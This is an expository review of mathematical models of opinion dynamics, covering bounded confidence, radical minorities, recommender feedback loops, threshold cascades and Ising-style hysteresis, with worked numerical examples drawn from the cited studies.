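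For example, two agents might start at 0.76 and 0.88, with the source at 1, and move halfway towards any opinion within 0.2 of their own. If the agents meet first, both move to 0.82, which is close enough to the source for it to draw them to 1. If the second agent hears the source twice before they meet, it moves to 0.94 and then to 0.97. The first agent is then 0.21 from the second and 0.24 from the source, so it stays at 0.76 unless it meets another agent within range.

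Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues (2006), in *How to make an efficient propaganda*, worked out when a fixed message persuades every agent in the pairwise model. All agents hear the message at once, after every T meetings between pairs. For a message at 0.1, the results depend on ε as follows.

| Bounded confidence ε | Who adopts a message at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Everyone, however often they hear it |
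| 0.4 to 0.9 | Everyone, unless they hear it too often |
| 0.28 to 0.4 | Everyone, but only if they hear it neither too often nor too rarely |
| Below 0.28 | Only agents with opinions near it, however often they hear it |

In one set of runs, 200 agents had ε = 0.4 and would have agreed on about 0.5 without the message. When they heard it every 1,150 meetings, or about 12 meetings per agent, all of them adopted it. When they heard it every 200 meetings, agents near the message converged on it quickly, while those at the far end drew some of the moderates into an opposing group at about 0.7. When they heard it every 2,700 meetings, many agents had already settled near 0.5, just too far from the message to be influenced by it.

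Repetition can divide a population that would otherwise have agreed. Carletti and colleagues liken this to the over-exposure that public figures try to avoid, though they offer no data on it. *The role of homophily in the emergence of opinion controversies* (2016) notes a similar pattern in several bounded-confidence studies, where media lost influence above some level of pressure. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014), which mixes agents with two levels of ε, found that when those levels are high, agents converge quickly on a strong message, which limits its following. When the levels are low, agents converge slowly enough for a stronger message to gain followers.

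*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) varies a source's strength by changing the weight of a constant signal rather than by repeating it. The model places a group of radicals, whose opinions stay fixed at 0.9, among 50 ordinary agents who average all opinions within ε of their own. A group of ten radicals has the same effect as one charismatic leader whose opinion counts ten times. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) extends this into a single model for all kinds of constant signals.

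For some values of ε, adding radicals reduced the number of ordinary agents who ended up at the radical position. For other values, a few radicals won over none of the ordinary agents, but as the radical group grew, its following jumped to all of them and then shrank.

An example with two ordinary agents shows why. They start at 0.56 and 0.72, with ε = 0.2, so only the second is close enough to the radicals at 0.9 to take them into account.

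- With one radical, the second agent averages 0.56, 0.72 and 0.9 and moves to 0.73, while the first moves to 0.64. They stay in contact, and after two more steps the first agent has reached 0.72, where the radical influences it directly. Both end at 0.9.
- With ten radicals, the second agent jumps to 0.86 in one step. The first moves to 0.64, as before, but the gap between them is now 0.22. It has lost its only link to the radicals and stays at 0.64.

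In the averaging formula, the radicals' share of the second agent's update rises from a third to five sixths. The larger source weight prevents agreement with the source here, although it would speed up agreement if there were no cut-off.

Hegselmann also let closed-mindedness spread, so that agents influenced by radicals became less open to others. This change generally reduced radicalization too, because agents who listened to fewer people passed on less of the radicals' influence. He presented all of this as preliminary. He ran each combination of settings once, from the same evenly spaced starting opinions, and warned that the random clumps and gaps in a real population might affect the results.

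In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) modeled two opposed groups and found many cases in which a stubborn group did best when it was of intermediate size and its opinion was neither too extreme nor too central.

### No influence or very little

All these results depend on the assumption that the source has exactly zero influence on people who differ from it too much. If the influence is small but not zero, nobody is permanently out of reach. Mazzitello's change from 0 to 1/11 was enough to reverse the effect of a stronger message.

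Even when the message cannot directly influence agents who share none of its traits, other small changes to the model can let it reach them. If agents sometimes pick up a random trait, those who share nothing with the message will eventually pick up one of its traits, and it can then influence them directly. Repulsion between agents can have a similar effect in models that place opinions on a scale. In *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (2010), when ε was small, the few agents who had not gathered around the message kept drifting across the whole range of opinions, so the message could still attract them. With a large ε and an extreme message, however, they formed a group at the opposite extreme.

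Diversity is more robust when it takes more than one contact to change a person's mind. Flache and Macy (2008), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, replaced one-to-one copying in Axelrod's model with influence from several neighbours at once. According to Stivala and Keeler, separate cultures then survive random changes that would otherwise have merged them. A community whose members reinforce one another's views might resist an outside message in the same way, though a result about random changes doesn't establish that.

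Assuming that a source has exactly zero direct influence on some people is reasonable if they can avoid it altogether. Someone who never watches a state channel gets nothing from it directly, however often it repeats its message. But Rodríguez and colleagues point out that mass media work hard to have something in common with everyone, offering sport, soap operas and music as well as news. A viewer who rejects a broadcaster's politics may still watch its football coverage.

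A very small influence takes longer to matter when people hear the source less often. If a holdout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking up something from each broadcast, the first success takes 1,000 broadcasts on average, which is less than three years for a daily listener and about 19 years for a weekly one. Neighbours may undo that first change, and then the wait starts again. Simulations can therefore stop too early to distinguish a very small influence from none. When Rodríguez and his co-authors cut the message's chance of influencing a complete stranger to 0.25 per cent and set trust to its maximum, the population quickly broke into separate cultures again at high q, although under their rules the holdouts could still have adopted the message later.

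## The view that personalised curation splits a population

In several models, a feed that seldom shows people opinions far from their own is enough to divide a population that would otherwise agree, even with no broadcaster and no intent to divide it. The case for this view is strongest when it combines two mechanisms. A feed that selects similar opinions keeps groups from merging, and a feed that learns from clicks can push people from the middle towards opposite ends of the opinion range.

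### Fewer meetings between distant opinions

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, changed one step of the pairwise bounded-confidence model. Two agents still move together (here, all the way to their midpoint) if their opinions differ by no more than ε. But they no longer meet purely at random. The chance that an agent meets someone at an opinion distance d is proportional to

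d^(−γ)

With γ = 0, an agent is equally likely to meet any other agent. With γ = 1, it is ten times as likely to meet someone at a distance of 0.05 as someone at 0.5, and with γ = 1.6 about 40 times as likely.

The simulations used 500 agents with random opinions between 0 and 1, and each result is an average over 85 runs. The cluster count gives small clusters less weight, so two equal clusters count as 2, but clusters of 400 and 100 agents count as 1.47. With ε = 0.35, the population reached consensus without curation, and extra clusters began to appear at about γ = 1.3. With ε = 0.32, they appeared before γ = 1, and the average count was close to two at γ = 1.6. With ε = 0.2, there were two clusters even without curation, and curation raised the count towards three.

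This is probably because curation speeds up agreement among like-minded agents relative to contact between the two sides. Agents in the middle, who could have linked the sides, join one of them early, and the two groups can end up more than ε apart.

Curation also delays consensus where it doesn't prevent it. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). On that curve, γ = 0.5 adds only about 10 per cent to the time, γ = 1 multiplies it by 2.7, and γ = 1.6 multiplies it by about 140. Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that even weak curation hinders consensus in practice, but their curve supports this only for values of γ around 1 or higher. The delay also occurs without bounded confidence. With ε = 1, everyone can influence everyone and consensus always follows, but under strong curation many clusters coexist for a long time first.

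A population that starts out divided is more likely to stay divided. When the simulation started with no agents near 0.5, agents needed a higher ε to reach consensus, and curation raised the required ε further.

Despite the paper's title, this is fragmentation and not polarization as defined here. When two agents move to their midpoint, the population's mean stays the same and its variance can only fall. Curation therefore leaves the population more divided than it would otherwise have been, but with opinions no further apart than at the start.

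### A loop between opinions and clicks

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, supply one with a single user and a news recommender. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and every article is either fully against (−1) or fully in favour (+1). The loop has four steps:

1. The recommender shows the user an article with position m.
2. The user, whose opinion is x, clicks on it with probability (1 + xm)/2. A user at 0.3 clicks on 65 per cent of articles in favour and 35 per cent of those against.
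3. The user's opinion moves towards the article whether or not the user clicks, because the headline alone has an effect.
4. The recommender updates the click rate for each position. Next time it shows the position with the higher rate, except that with probability r it shows the other one.

The influence rule is the familiar one with anchoring α and source weight λ, except that the user has no friends and the rest of the weight goes to the user's own last opinion:

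x(t+1) = α x(0) + λ m(t) + (1 − α − λ) x(t)

The source's position now depends on the user's clicks. In most runs the recommender settles on one position, and the user's opinion then averages

(α x(0) ± λ(1 − 2r)) / (α + λ)

with a plus if the recommender settles on articles in favour and a minus if it settles on articles against. Suppose α and λ are both 0.15 and the user starts at 0.3. The outcomes then depend on r as follows.

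| Chance r of showing the less-clicked position | Average opinion if the feed settles on "in favour" | Average opinion if it settles on "against" | Click rate in the "in favour" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 77% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 60% |
| 0.50 (no personalisation) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |

A mild supporter can therefore become a firm supporter or an opponent, depending partly on chance early on. The recommender starts by showing one article for and one against. About 13 per cent of the time, this user clicks only on the article against, and the recommender then begins to favour that side. Later clicks can correct the mistake, but by then the user's opinion has started to move towards the articles shown.

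The last row shows why Rossi and colleagues treat random exploration as a remedy with a drawback. More randomness keeps the user's opinion nearer to where an unpersonalised feed would leave it, but also lowers the click rate. They prove that, for any given user, the relationship between extra clicks and the shift in opinion does not depend on r, so adjusting r cannot raise one without changing the other. Unlike some recommenders in later models, this one does not plan these effects and only repeats what has drawn clicks.

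The formula produces polarization when applied to a whole population. With r = 0.05 and the same weights, users who all start at 0 split into two groups at about 0.45 and −0.45. Users who start at 1 or −1 end at about 0.95 or −0.95, so the feed makes extreme opinions slightly more moderate.

Much of this depends on the assumption that articles sit only at +1 or −1. A user who averages their opinion with such items has to move towards an extreme if most of the items are on one side. Davidson and Ye (2025) relax this assumption in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*. Their model has many users, and its content takes a range of evenly spaced positions. Users can like, dislike or ignore an item and watch it for varying lengths of time, and the recommender uses these reactions along with what is popular with others.

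In their simulations, populations that started out neutral polarized more easily, while the feed did not make already polarized populations worse, as the simpler formula would suggest. When content came in many positions, it hardly changed opinions, probably because the feed could match each user's view closely. When there were few positions, neutral content reduced polarization. So did viral content, perhaps because it gave people on both sides the same things to watch. The loop is therefore most divisive when nearly all the content is strongly for or against.

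Contact with other people doesn't necessarily break the loop. The physicist Giordano De Marzo and his co-authors added personalised information to the voter model. *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2021) describes this approach as one where the platform records all of a person's past opinions and influences the person to keep the opinion they have held longest.

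A simplified version shows how little personalisation this requires. At each update, an agent adopts the platform's suggestion with probability λ and otherwise copies a random member of the population. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the platform suggests +1 to half of the agents and −1 to the other half. An agent whose suggestion is +1 then holds that opinion for

λ + (1 − λ)/2 = 0.55

of the time. That is a bare majority, but it is enough for the platform to keep suggesting +1. The split sustains itself as long as the larger side has less than 1/(2(1 − λ)) of the population, or about 56 per cent here. Beyond that, agents on the smaller side spend most of their time with the majority opinion, and their suggestions change too. With λ above one half, any split can last.

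De Marzo and his co-authors found that a population avoids a lasting split only if the personalised influence is weak and the number of agents is below a threshold. Random fluctuations can carry a small population past the 56 per cent limit and on to consensus, but in a large population they are too small to do this.

### When creators adapt to their audience

Content creators also respond to recommendations, because they want an audience. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove that when users and creators both adapt, lasting variety is impossible under fairly broad conditions.

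One model represents each user's taste and each creator's style as an arrow of fixed length in a space with any number of dimensions. Users like content whose arrow is less than 90 degrees from their own. They turn towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Creators turn towards the users in their audience who like their work and away from those who don't. A user and a creator 60 degrees apart therefore tend to align, while a pair 120 degrees apart tends to end up pointing in opposite directions.

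The theorem states that, from almost every starting point, all users and creators eventually gather around one direction or around two exactly opposite ones. It has these assumptions:

- Every creator always has at least some fixed minimum chance of being shown to every user.
- Liked or disliked content always has at least a minimum effect on the user.
- Creators respond only to whether a user likes them, not to how much.
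- Users do not change too fast, and creators change more slowly still.

The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite series of recommendations would bring everyone into one or two clusters, and that nobody leaves these clusters afterwards. Since every recommendation has some minimum chance of occurring, such a series will eventually happen. The limits on speed only simplify the proof, and nearly all the simulations polarized without them.

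This result supports the view less than the word "polarization" in the title suggests. The theorem rules out lasting variety but not consensus, since a single cluster also satisfies it. It gives no indication of how long the process takes, and the right series of recommendations could take a very long time to occur. It also assumes that people recoil from content they dislike, which is disputed.

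Random exploration has the opposite effect in Rossi and colleagues' model, where it moderates the user. Here, a small chance of seeing any creator guarantees the result. Lin and colleagues explain that creators share more of their audience when recommendations are less personalised, so they adapt to the same people and become more alike.

One simulation placed 100 users and 50 creators in a ten-dimensional space. Its measure of polarisation is 1 when all creators point in the same or opposite directions. Polarisation reached 1.00 under a weakly personalised recommender that could show any creator to any user. It was 0.35 when each user could see only the five most relevant creators, and 0.27 when each could see only one. Randomly scattered creators would also score about 0.27, so the original variety survived in that last case.

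However, each user saw almost no variety, because personalisation in this model preserves differences across the population by narrowing what each person sees. Unpersonalised recommendations polarised the population faster than strongly personalised ones, and simulations that started from real film ratings gave a similar result. If creators do adapt in this way, making feeds less personal to prevent a split could speed it up.

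### Friends, and who recommends them

Platforms also recommend people to connect with. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses a voter model in which the network changes along with opinions. At each step, a random agent either copies a neighbour or replaces one of its links with a link to someone who shares its opinion. In one version, the agent can choose anyone who shares its opinion, which represents free choice. In the other, it can choose only among friends of friends, which represents a platform's suggestions.

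The 100 agents reached consensus when they formed no new links. When they often chose new links freely, they split into two separate groups of almost equal size, one for each opinion. When new links came from friend-of-a-friend suggestions, the network broke into many small groups and isolated individuals. In networks where friends tended to know one another from the start, the most common group size was only about 8 per cent of the population. Networks of 200 and 400 agents behaved similarly.

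The preference for like-minded contacts was therefore enough to split the population without any algorithm. The number of groups depended on the algorithm and on the rule that every new contact replaces an old one. A platform that only added contacts would not cut anyone off, and some of the new links might reconnect separate groups.

In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2018) kept the network fixed and varied how the platform selected posts from friends. Their 100,000 simulated users held opinion A or B, saw up to 20 posts at a time and copied opinions from those posts, as in the voter model. The platform either chose posts at random or put the oldest, the newest or those matching the user's current opinion first.

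When the population started evenly divided, none of these filters changed the overall shares. When only 20 per cent started with A, the preference filter cut that share to between 6 and 9 per cent, while the other three left it unchanged. The minority shrank because its users soon ran out of matching posts, and the platform filled the remaining places in their feeds with posts from the other side. Users with the majority opinion had plenty of matching posts to fill theirs. A filter can therefore favour the larger opinion even when it applies the same rule to both.

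Like-minded neighbourhoods formed even when the overall shares stayed at 50–50, mainly in networks where people's friends were also friends with one another. They also formed under the unpersonalised filters. When the feed showed only five posts, random and newest-first selection produced stronger local clustering than the preference filter. People in these networks copied mostly from the same small circle, so removing personalisation from the feed would not have restored contact between the groups.

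The influence rule matters here as well. In the model of Peralta and colleagues, the platform hides each disagreeing contact with probability b. If a share x of a person's contacts disagree, the share the person sees is

(1 − b) x / (1 − b x)

With b = 0.5, if 40 per cent of a person's contacts disagree with them, only 25 per cent of the contacts they see do. The researchers had earlier found that, in networks of two communities, this filter led the communities to opposite opinions when people copied one contact at a time. When several contacts had to influence a person together, both opinions tended to coexist.

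A platform can also hide one side more than the other. If the population is evenly divided and the platform hides half of the +1 contacts from people at −1 but nothing from people at +1, people at −1 disagree with 33 per cent of the contacts they see, while people at +1 disagree with 50 per cent. More people then switch to −1 than away from it. Peralta and colleagues found that a strong enough imbalance can determine the final opinion of the whole population. The platform then has much the same effect as a dominant source, although it publishes nothing itself.

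Curation can also slow the spread of a dominant source's opinion. Perra and Rocha replaced a share of the posts in everyone's feed, chosen at random, with posts for A. When this share was one post in 20, A generally spread more slowly under the preference filter than under random or newest-first selection, especially in networks where like-minded neighbourhoods had formed. When it was one in ten, almost everyone held A after 500 steps, whichever filter the platform used and even if only 20 per cent had started with A.

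### Large individual shifts in a stable population

Feeds can change many people's opinions without changing the totals. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) extends the single-user loop to a large population and lets content take any position. In the simplest case, the recommender draws one random item for each user and then keeps showing that user items with the same position u. The user's opinion then moves a fraction λ/(α + λ) of the way to u, the same fraction by which a population's mean moves towards a single fixed source.

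Applying this to two groups shows changes that a poll could miss. Suppose 500 people start at −1 and 500 at +1, and each person's item is equally likely to be at −1 or +1. Set α = 0.02 and λ = 0.08. In each group, about 250 people get items that match their opinion and stay where they are. The other 250 or so get items from the opposite side and move from −1 to 0.6 in the first group, and from +1 to −0.6 in the second.

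A poll of which side people are on shows 500 on each side both before and after, even though half of the population has changed sides. Without anchoring, the people who switched would move all the way to the opposite end, and even a poll of opinion strength would show no difference.

Lanzetti and colleagues work through the same effect for opinions and items that follow the same bell curve, with no anchoring. The distribution of opinions doesn't change, but the root-mean-square shift per user is 1.4 standard deviations. They also simulated recommenders that regularly tried new items and kept the ones users responded to best. With little anchoring, the settings that shifted individual opinions most tended to change the overall distribution least. This mismatch disappeared when anchoring was stronger.

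The example works because the mix of items matches the initial mix of opinions. If 70 per cent of the items were at +1, about 700 people would end up on that side and a poll would show the change. The match might be fairly close on a platform where users write the posts themselves, if people on both sides post equally often.

A split also requires the recommender to keep giving each person the same kind of item. If it draws a new random item at every step, each user's opinion averages over many items. Without anchoring, opinions then form something close to a bell curve around the average item, even if the items come from two opposed camps. This is another case in which exploration prevents a split, because users in this model never move their opinions away from the items they see.

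If each poll questions a new sample, stable results are therefore weak evidence that feeds do not change people's opinions, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the total. They are better evidence that feeds have not moved the country as a whole towards one side. Detecting individual shifts requires following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people who had a different feed, as the field experiments discussed later do.

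## The view that amplified exposure sets off cascades

A feed that favours posts by people who have joined in makes an action look more common than it is. If people act once enough others seem to have acted, a small exaggeration can be enough for one person's action to spread to many others. Slightly more exposure moves opinions slightly further or faster when people average the views they see, but under the threshold rule it may have no effect or lead nearly everyone to act.

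### Granovetter's two crowds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of rioters that person must see before joining. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

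If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as peaceful citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

If x is the share of the crowd that has joined and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x, then

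x(t+1) = F(x(t))

and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(x) = x.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but thresholds that follow a bell curve also produce a sudden jump. When the average threshold is 25, raising the standard deviation from just below 12.2 to just above it increases the number of rioters from about six to nearly the whole crowd.

### Showing each participant twice

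Granovetter's second crowd can illustrate what a feed might do, though his article doesn't discuss feeds. Suppose people follow events through a feed that shows every rioter twice, and they take each appearance for a different person. The lone rioter now looks like two, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. Those three rioters look like six, and the actual number of rioters grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and then 100.

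In general, if the feed multiplies the visible share of participants by an amplification a, the crowd stops at a solution of

x = F(a·x)

The share that people see is y = a·x. Participation keeps growing as long as F(y) > y/a, or equivalently a > y/F(y). Raising a therefore removes the low stopping point once a exceeds the highest value of y/F(y) at low participation. In the second crowd that value is 2, because one rioter has to look like two for participation to grow, so doubling is just enough.

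For a large population with bell-shaped thresholds averaging 25 per cent, the amplification needed depends heavily on how much the thresholds vary.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share that joins without amplification | Amplification above which nearly everyone joins |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 4% | 1.06 |
| 10 points | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| 8 points | 0.1% | 10 |

A feed that exaggerates participation by a tenth would set off a cascade in the first population and have almost no effect on the other two. All three have the same average threshold, so a survey that reported only the average would give the same result for each.

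A curator can also prevent a cascade by setting a below 1. When thresholds have a standard deviation of 13 points, nearly everyone joins if the feed is accurate, but the cascade stops at about 6 per cent if the curator hides one participant in five (a = 0.8). In Granovetter's first crowd, any a below 1 stops the riot at one person. The curator has to act early, because hiding a fifth of the crowd once everyone has joined still leaves 80 per cent in view.

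Amplification cannot start a cascade when nobody has acted, because multiplying zero participants by any factor still gives zero. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one and nobody has a threshold of zero. Everyone wants to act, but each person waits for someone else to go first, so nobody ever does. A feed that exaggerates participation would not change this, but a single fake participant would be enough to start the cascade.

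The illustration also depends on whether people respond to the number of rioters or the proportion. If they respond to the proportion, and the feed still shows each bystander once, then showing the lone rioter twice gives 2 appearances out of 101, or 1.98 per cent. This is just short of the 2 per cent that the next two people need, so the riot stays at one person. Showing the rioter three times would restart the cascade.

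Granovetter considered a similar case in which people give friends twice the weight of strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would normally stay out if 48 people in a crowd of 100 had joined. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, the perceived share rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. If most of the friends had stayed out, the same weighting would have lowered the perceived share.

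### Several sources, or one source several times

The doubled feed assumes that people treat repeated messages from one person as if they came from several people. They may not, because threshold contagion can depend on how many different people someone hears from, which is the main way it differs from a disease. In a disease, each contact carries some chance of infection, whether the contacts are with one carrier or many. If each contact carries a 5 per cent chance, 20 contacts with the same person give a 64 per cent chance of infection.

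Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, use the term "complex contagion" for behaviour that spreads only when a person has contact with two or more adopters. Twenty messages from one friend count as one source. Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might need more than one source. A strike is safer when others have joined it, a strange story is more believable when different people tell it, and an odd fashion is less embarrassing once friends wear it.

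This requirement changes which social ties matter. A disease travels fast through long ties, which connect people who have no friends in common, because one such tie can carry it to a distant community. Centola and Macy placed people on a ring where each knows the two nearest on either side. A single long tie creates a shortcut across the ring if the threshold is one, but a threshold of two requires three ties between the same two neighbourhoods, and a threshold of n requires n(n + 1)/2. Randomly placed ties rarely connect the same two neighbourhoods in this way. If they replace local ties, they can also break the chain of overlapping friendships that the behaviour was spreading through.

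Centola and Macy also distinguish thresholds that count adopters from thresholds set as a fraction of a person's contacts. The network scientist Duncan Watts used fractional thresholds in 2002. Someone with a threshold of one quarter needs one adopter among four contacts but ten among 40. Under fractional thresholds, a platform that gives people more connections can therefore make them harder to influence, unless its feed mainly shows the contacts who have adopted.

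### What a little randomness changes

Both Granovetter's fragile crowds and the weakness of long ties depend on people following their thresholds exactly. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people sometimes join too early, fail to join or drop out, and these errors are most likely when participation is near their threshold. They drew crowds of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the others failed. With an average error rate of 3 per cent, all the crowds reached full participation within about 25 steps.

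On this account, a feed might get credit for a cascade that would have happened anyway. But the errors are not negligible where they matter most. Under the formula used, a person with a threshold of 10 has a 12 per cent chance of joining at each step even when nobody else has joined. Crowds of ten also remained unpredictable, because they had fewer opportunities for a lucky error and their thresholds varied more by chance.

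Randomness in adoption can also restore the advantage of long ties. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) took the same ring with a threshold of two, replaced half of the ties with random long ones, and gave people a small probability of adopting after contact with just one adopter. The behaviour first spreads slowly along the ring through these rare early adoptions. Once it covers a long enough stretch, two long ties from that stretch are likely to reach the same distant person, who then meets the threshold and adopts.

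The time this takes grows roughly with the square root of the population, whereas on the original ring it grows in proportion to the population. The result holds only if q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a population of a million, and if people stick with a behaviour for a while. If they reconsider from scratch at every step, most early adopters drop out before anyone can join them.

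Eckles and colleagues note that people in field studies quite often adopt after contact with a single adopter, which favours their model over one with strict thresholds. Their model implies that platforms could spread a behaviour faster by suggesting strangers than by suggesting friends of friends, whereas a strict-threshold model implies the opposite.

### Bots, names and maize

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested on Twitter whether separate sources matter more than repetition. They ran 39 bots that passed for human and together had about 25,000 followers. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and another for pictures of celebrities' faces on turkeys. Each bot posted two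 original tweets per hashtag and retweeted the other bots' tweets. The researchers recorded which followers retweeted them.

One model gave every tweet a user saw the same independent chance of producing a retweet. In a second model, the chance depended on how many different bots had reached the user, and it rose steeply around a threshold. The second model fitted better at every assumed probability that a user sees a given tweet, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The first predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many exposures, as one would expect if repetition by the same account adds little.

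However, the models being compared differ both in what they count and in the shape of the response, so the better fit might come mostly from counting sources, with or without a threshold. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or several, and users who follow back half a dozen unfamiliar accounts may be more willing to retweet in the first place.

The experiment provides even less evidence about ranking algorithms. The researchers did not know which tweets users had actually seen, and the bots made it look as if more people were taking part but did not change how Twitter selected posts. Retweeting also takes almost no effort, and a user who retweets a post has not necessarily changed their mind.

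A second experiment, reported by Centola and three co-authors in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), tested whether a minority could change an established habit. In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, randomly matched pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face and earned money when they succeeded. After a group had settled on a name, planted participants began to insist on another. Most of the others switched when the planted participants made up about 25 per cent of the group or more, but smaller minorities generally failed to change the name.

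If a feed made people twice as likely to encounter each member of such a minority as anyone else, a minority of one in seven would account for a quarter of all encounters. It is unknown whether that would be enough, because the experiment matched people evenly and had no feed. Its participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another and were paid to agree, so people with a stake in a political or religious position would probably be harder to tip. The experiment also had only ten groups, which is too few to locate a tipping point precisely.

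Field evidence suggests that separate sources matter outside the laboratory too. In *Complex Contagions*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) review an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi that promoted pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields. Local extension workers chose whom to train in some villages, and researchers chose using models of complex contagion in others. Three years later, the technique had not spread at all in 45 per cent of the villages where extension workers chose, and the villages where researchers chose were 56 per cent more likely to have adopted it.

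Guilbeault and colleagues also count the spread of Skype as complex contagion, because a person's probability of adopting it was proportional to the fraction of their contacts who had. This pattern is closer to the voter model's copying rule than to a threshold. With a proportional response, amplification would speed up adoption, but no particular level of exposure would suddenly set off a stalled cascade. The evidence therefore supports the need for social reinforcement better than it supports the sharp thresholds in Granovetter's crowds.

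The same review cites a study of Twitter's early growth in which mass media measurably increased adoption, but influence between peers accounted for most adoption. A dominant source such as a broadcaster may therefore matter mainly by creating the first adopters, from whom adoption spreads between peers.

### Cascades that carry opinions

In the models so far, people decide whether to act, and their opinions are secondary. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) combines cascades with Friedkin and Johnsen's anchored averaging. A user posts something, each follower who sees it may reshare it, and every share also conveys the sharer's current opinion. Users update their opinions only the first time they see the post. Well-connected users tend to see a post early, when few people have shared it, so they encounter fewer opposing opinions than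 in ordinary averaging. Their opinions change less, and the opinions of users at the edge of the network move towards theirs.

In their follow-up, *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (2026), Biondi and colleagues simulated two communities of users with opposite opinions and few links between them. Ordinary anchored averaging brought the communities closer together, while cascades largely preserved the gap. But they compared opinions after 15 cascades with the opinions that ordinary averaging eventually settled on, so some of the remaining gap may exist only because the cascade simulation stopped sooner.

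The 2025 paper reports that the model closely matched real cascades of retweets about the 2015 Nepal earthquake in a network of about 26,000 users. The researchers took the sequence of retweets from recorded data, but they assigned the users' starting opinions themselves and calculated the "real" opinion changes by applying their own influence rule to that sequence. The test therefore shows that their simplified cascades resemble actual ones, but it cannot show that retweets change people's opinions. The calculated changes were also negligible, because most users rarely reshared anything.

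Neither version includes a recommender, and both treat sharing like the spread of a disease, so seeing one share can be enough to prompt another. Amplification would have a tipping point there too, but it would depend on how many people see each share, whereas Granovetter's depends on how many people seem to have joined already. Suppose each share reaches 50 new people, each with a 1.6 per cent chance of resharing the post, about the average in the Nepal data. Each share then leads to an average of 0.8 more, and a typical post dies out after about five shares in all. If the platform showed each share to 100 new people instead, each would lead to 1.6 more, and the post could spread widely.

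## The view that a shifted opinion stays shifted

Once a cascade has reached nearly everyone, ending the amplification that started it may not reverse it, because people now see a crowd that really is large. More generally, in models borrowed from the physics of magnets, a temporary push can change a population's opinion permanently, or at least for a very long time. Physicists call this dependence on past pushes hysteresis.

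In averaging models, shifted opinions persist only weakly. Without anchoring, a population that agrees with a broadcaster keeps its opinion after the broadcaster stops, but a rival with a tiny source weight can then shift everyone's opinion. If opinions are anchored, they drift back on their own. In the Ising model, conformity can hold the new opinion in place even against a moderate push the other way.

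### Conformity, randomness and a push

The Ising model of yes-or-no opinions has three quantities. J is the strength of conformity, T is the amount of randomness in people's choices (temperature, in the original physics), and h is the external field, which here represents a media campaign. Let m be the average opinion, from −1 if everyone says "no" to +1 if everyone says "yes". If people respond to this average, the external-field rule described earlier gives the probability of "yes" as

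P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(J·m + h)/T))

A person's expected opinion is P(yes) − P(no), which simplifies to tanh((J·m + h)/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In a large population, the average settles when it equals this expected opinion:

m = tanh((J·m + h)/T)

This is a mean-field model, since one population average has replaced all the individual agents.

The equation's solutions are the values of m where the graphs of its two sides cross. Plotted against m, the left side is a straight diagonal and the right side is an S-shaped curve. With no push, the curve passes through the origin with slope J/T. If T is above J, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere, so they cross only at m = 0, an even split.

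If T is below J, the curve starts out steeper than the diagonal and rises above it. But the curve can never exceed 1, so the two cross again at a large "yes" majority. By symmetry, they also cross at an equally large "no" majority. The even split is still a solution, but an unstable one. If chance gives "yes" a slight lead, the curve is above the diagonal, so people who reconsider favour "yes" by more than the population does. The lead then grows until it reaches the "yes" crossing.

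A push towards "yes" slides the curve to the left, which brings the "no" crossing and the unstable crossing closer together. They merge when the curve only just touches the diagonal, and *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) defines the critical field by this point. Under any stronger push, the "yes" majority is the only solution left. The critical push is

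√(J(J − T)) − T·artanh(√(1 − T/J))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

### When the push ends

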